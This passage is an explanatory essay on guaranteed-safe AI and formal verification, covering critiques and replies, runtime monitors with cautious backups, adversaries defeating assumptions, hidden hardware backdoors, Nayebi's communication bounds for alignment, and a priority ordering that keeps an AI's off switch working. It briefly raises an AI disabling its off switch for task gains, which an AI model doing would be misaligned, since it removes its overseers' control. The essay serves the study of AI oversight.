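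Predicting harm to people is even harder. Dickson notes that a leading simulation in 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of one unusually simple cell, while a human body has about 36 trillion cells.

Nora Ammann, a co-author of the 2024 paper, replied early in 2025 with *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. She argues that a model doesn't have to be exact, as long as the range of outcomes it allows includes what happens. For example, a prediction that a machine will stay below 50 degrees can be correct without giving the exact temperature. Engineers can also add a monitor that compares the model with incoming data and switches to a cautious backup system when the two don't match.

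Dickson had also accused supporters of promising a failure rate of zero. Agustin Martinez Suñe answered that the specification can include probabilities, so a proof might show that the chance of harm is below a stated level. Ammann adds that such a guarantee can be useful even if it covers only a short time. In one design, a verifier checks only whether a backup controller could still recover the system after the next two steps. If not, the backup takes over.

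Ammann suggests checking whether any protein in a new virus could help it enter a human cell, instead of simulating a whole body. This would rule out some useful gene therapies, but Ammann accepts that loss. The check also covers only one route to harm. A DNA sequence could instead code for a poison that doesn't need a virus to deliver it. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds said that this kind of proposal would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

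Omohundro has since described a more modest plan, in which a synthesiser makes only the DNA sequences that a biosafety board has approved. Software can enforce that rule without predicting what a sequence does to a human body. But the 2023 paper had promised more, including AI that would produce only biochemical designs that were "provably safe for humans", a judgement the newer plan leaves to the board.

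Even with a good model, the actual machine may not match the one described in the proof. Dickson mentions manufacturing defects and hidden backdoors. Ammann proposes tamper-resistant hardware and cryptography that ties each proof to a particular system. The guarantee then also depends on that hardware.

Ammann doesn't expect the approach to work for chatbots, or wherever the outcome depends on what particular individuals do. It suits systems that scientists already understand well, such as electrical grids and supply chains. Hatfield-Dodds attended the workshop where Dalrymple and colleagues drafted their paper. In a comment on Ammann's reply, he complained that supporters use narrow examples to argue that the approach is feasible, but talk about advanced AI in general to argue that it is important. That criticism is fair to the 2023 paper, but less so to Ammann's narrower version. Hatfield-Dodds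 also called the approach "vaporware" and said that runtime monitoring would be pointless if there were really a guarantee. But the guarantee holds only while the model is accurate, and the monitor checks whether it is.

AI has become much better at proving theorems since then. Ammann reported that success on one benchmark had risen from 26% to 63% in a year, and AI has since proved the Unique Games Conjecture. This bears out Tegmark and Omohundro's prediction about proof search. But Dickson had already agreed that AI would help with proofs, and doubted that it would help enough with modelling the world. A proof in pure mathematics is little evidence about how well AI can help with modelling.

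### How much assurance an assumption buys

In *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, Sanjit Seshia, Dorsa Sadigh and Shankar Sastry ask what verification can still achieve when a complete guarantee is out of reach. They note that engineers modeling a partly self-driving car may not know how many other road users to include. A very cautious model can produce so many false alarms that it becomes useless, which is a problem for Ammann's approach too. They conclude that engineers must settle for incomplete or unsound methods. Yampolskiy quotes that conclusion as evidence that AI is unverifiable, but engineers can read it as advice on which guarantee to give up. Seshia also co-authored the 2024 paper on guaranteed safe AI, so the two approaches are compatible.

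Suppose a verifier must decide whether a car travelling at 20 metres per second (72 kilometres per hour) can stop before reaching an obstacle. Ignoring reaction time, the stopping distance is the speed squared divided by twice the braking rate. The verifier has to assume a braking rate, which depends on the road.

| Assumed braking rate | Distance the car must keep | Roads on which the verdict is sound |
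|---|---|---|
| 8 m/s² | 25 metres | Dry |
| 4 m/s² | 50 metres | Dry or wet |
| 1 m/s² | 200 metres | Dry, wet or icy |

More cautious assumptions cover more roads but reject more manoeuvres that would have been safe. If 95% of journeys are on dry or wet roads, the second assumption covers them with a quarter of the distance the third requires. A sensor that measures grip could let the car use the shorter distance when the road is dry.

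The figure of 95% is useful only if nobody is trying to cause a crash. Tegmark and Omohundro object that an adversary can manipulate evidence, for example by pouring oil on the road, which makes past weather records irrelevant. Against a capable adversary, engineers need an assumption that the adversary cannot break, or a way to limit the damage when an assumption fails.

### Nayebi's lower bounds

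At the AAAI conference on artificial intelligence in January 2026, Aran Nayebi presented work that estimates the minimum amount of communication needed for alignment. In Nayebi's model, N agents, some human and some artificial, exchange messages about M objectives until, with high probability, their estimates of each objective agree to within an error ε. In the worst case this takes at least on the order of MN² log(1/ε) bits, even if the agents have unlimited computing power.

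With one person, one AI system, a million objectives and an error of 1%, the formula gives about 27 million bits, ignoring a constant factor. Under further assumptions about how the agents communicate, the number of bits also grows in proportion to D, the number of situations the objectives must distinguish. Fifty yes-or-no features allow about 10¹⁵ situations.

A commenter objected that pretraining, in which a language model learns from huge amounts of text, may already supply most of the necessary information. If the model can work out complicated human values from the text, the commenter argued, developers only have to point it to what it has learned. Nayebi replied that constructing such a pointer means choosing among the same possibilities, so the bound applies no matter where the bits come from. The commenter agreed but noted that pretraining on 30 trillion tokens supplies about 10¹⁵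 bits, and that some bits are much easier to obtain than others.

Both points are correct. The first bound concerns the total amount of information, while the commenter is discussing how hard it is to obtain. Pretraining supplies far more than 27 million bits, so this bound needn't be a practical obstacle if enough of the text bears on human values. The second bound is more serious, because each additional yes-or-no feature can double D. But it is a worst-case bound on the resources required, not a minimum failure rate, and many real situations may call for the same behaviour.

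Nayebi recommends using fewer objectives and focusing on the situations where mistakes are most dangerous. A second paper proposes five objectives in strict order of priority: defer to people, keep the off switch working, tell the truth, avoid irreversible effects and, last, do the task. No gain on the task can justify disabling the switch. The proposal relaxes the goal from matching all human values to keeping AI under human control.

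### The cost of a wrong label

People can agree on the theorems and still disagree about whether to continue a project. Let q be the chance that a failure is a structural limit, V the value of success, c the cost of trying, and L the loss from relying on a check that cannot work. If the project succeeds whenever there is no limit, it is worth continuing when

(1 − q)V > c + qL

Suppose V is 30, c is 10 and q is 0.5, so the left side is 15. If L is 0, the right side is 10, so the team should continue. If L is 20, the right side is 20, so the team should stop, even though the evidence about the limit is the same.

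Rearranging the formula shows that the team should continue if q is below (V − c)/(V + L), which is 67% when L is 0 and 40% when L is 20. Someone who fears extinction, as Yampolskiy does, would set L so high that even a small chance of a limit is a reason to stop.

Relaxing the guarantee can make the project worthwhile again. Suppose a narrower guarantee is worth only 20, but the chance that a limit rules it out is 10%. With the same cost and an L of 20, the left side is 18 and the right side is 12, so the team should try for the narrower guarantee.

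The formula also assumes that if there is a limit, people will always rely on the useless check. If there is only a one-in-four chance that they will, the expected loss in the original example falls from 10 to 2.5. The right side is then 12.5, below the 15 on the left, so the team can reasonably continue its research as long as it keeps the check out of use until there is good evidence that it works.
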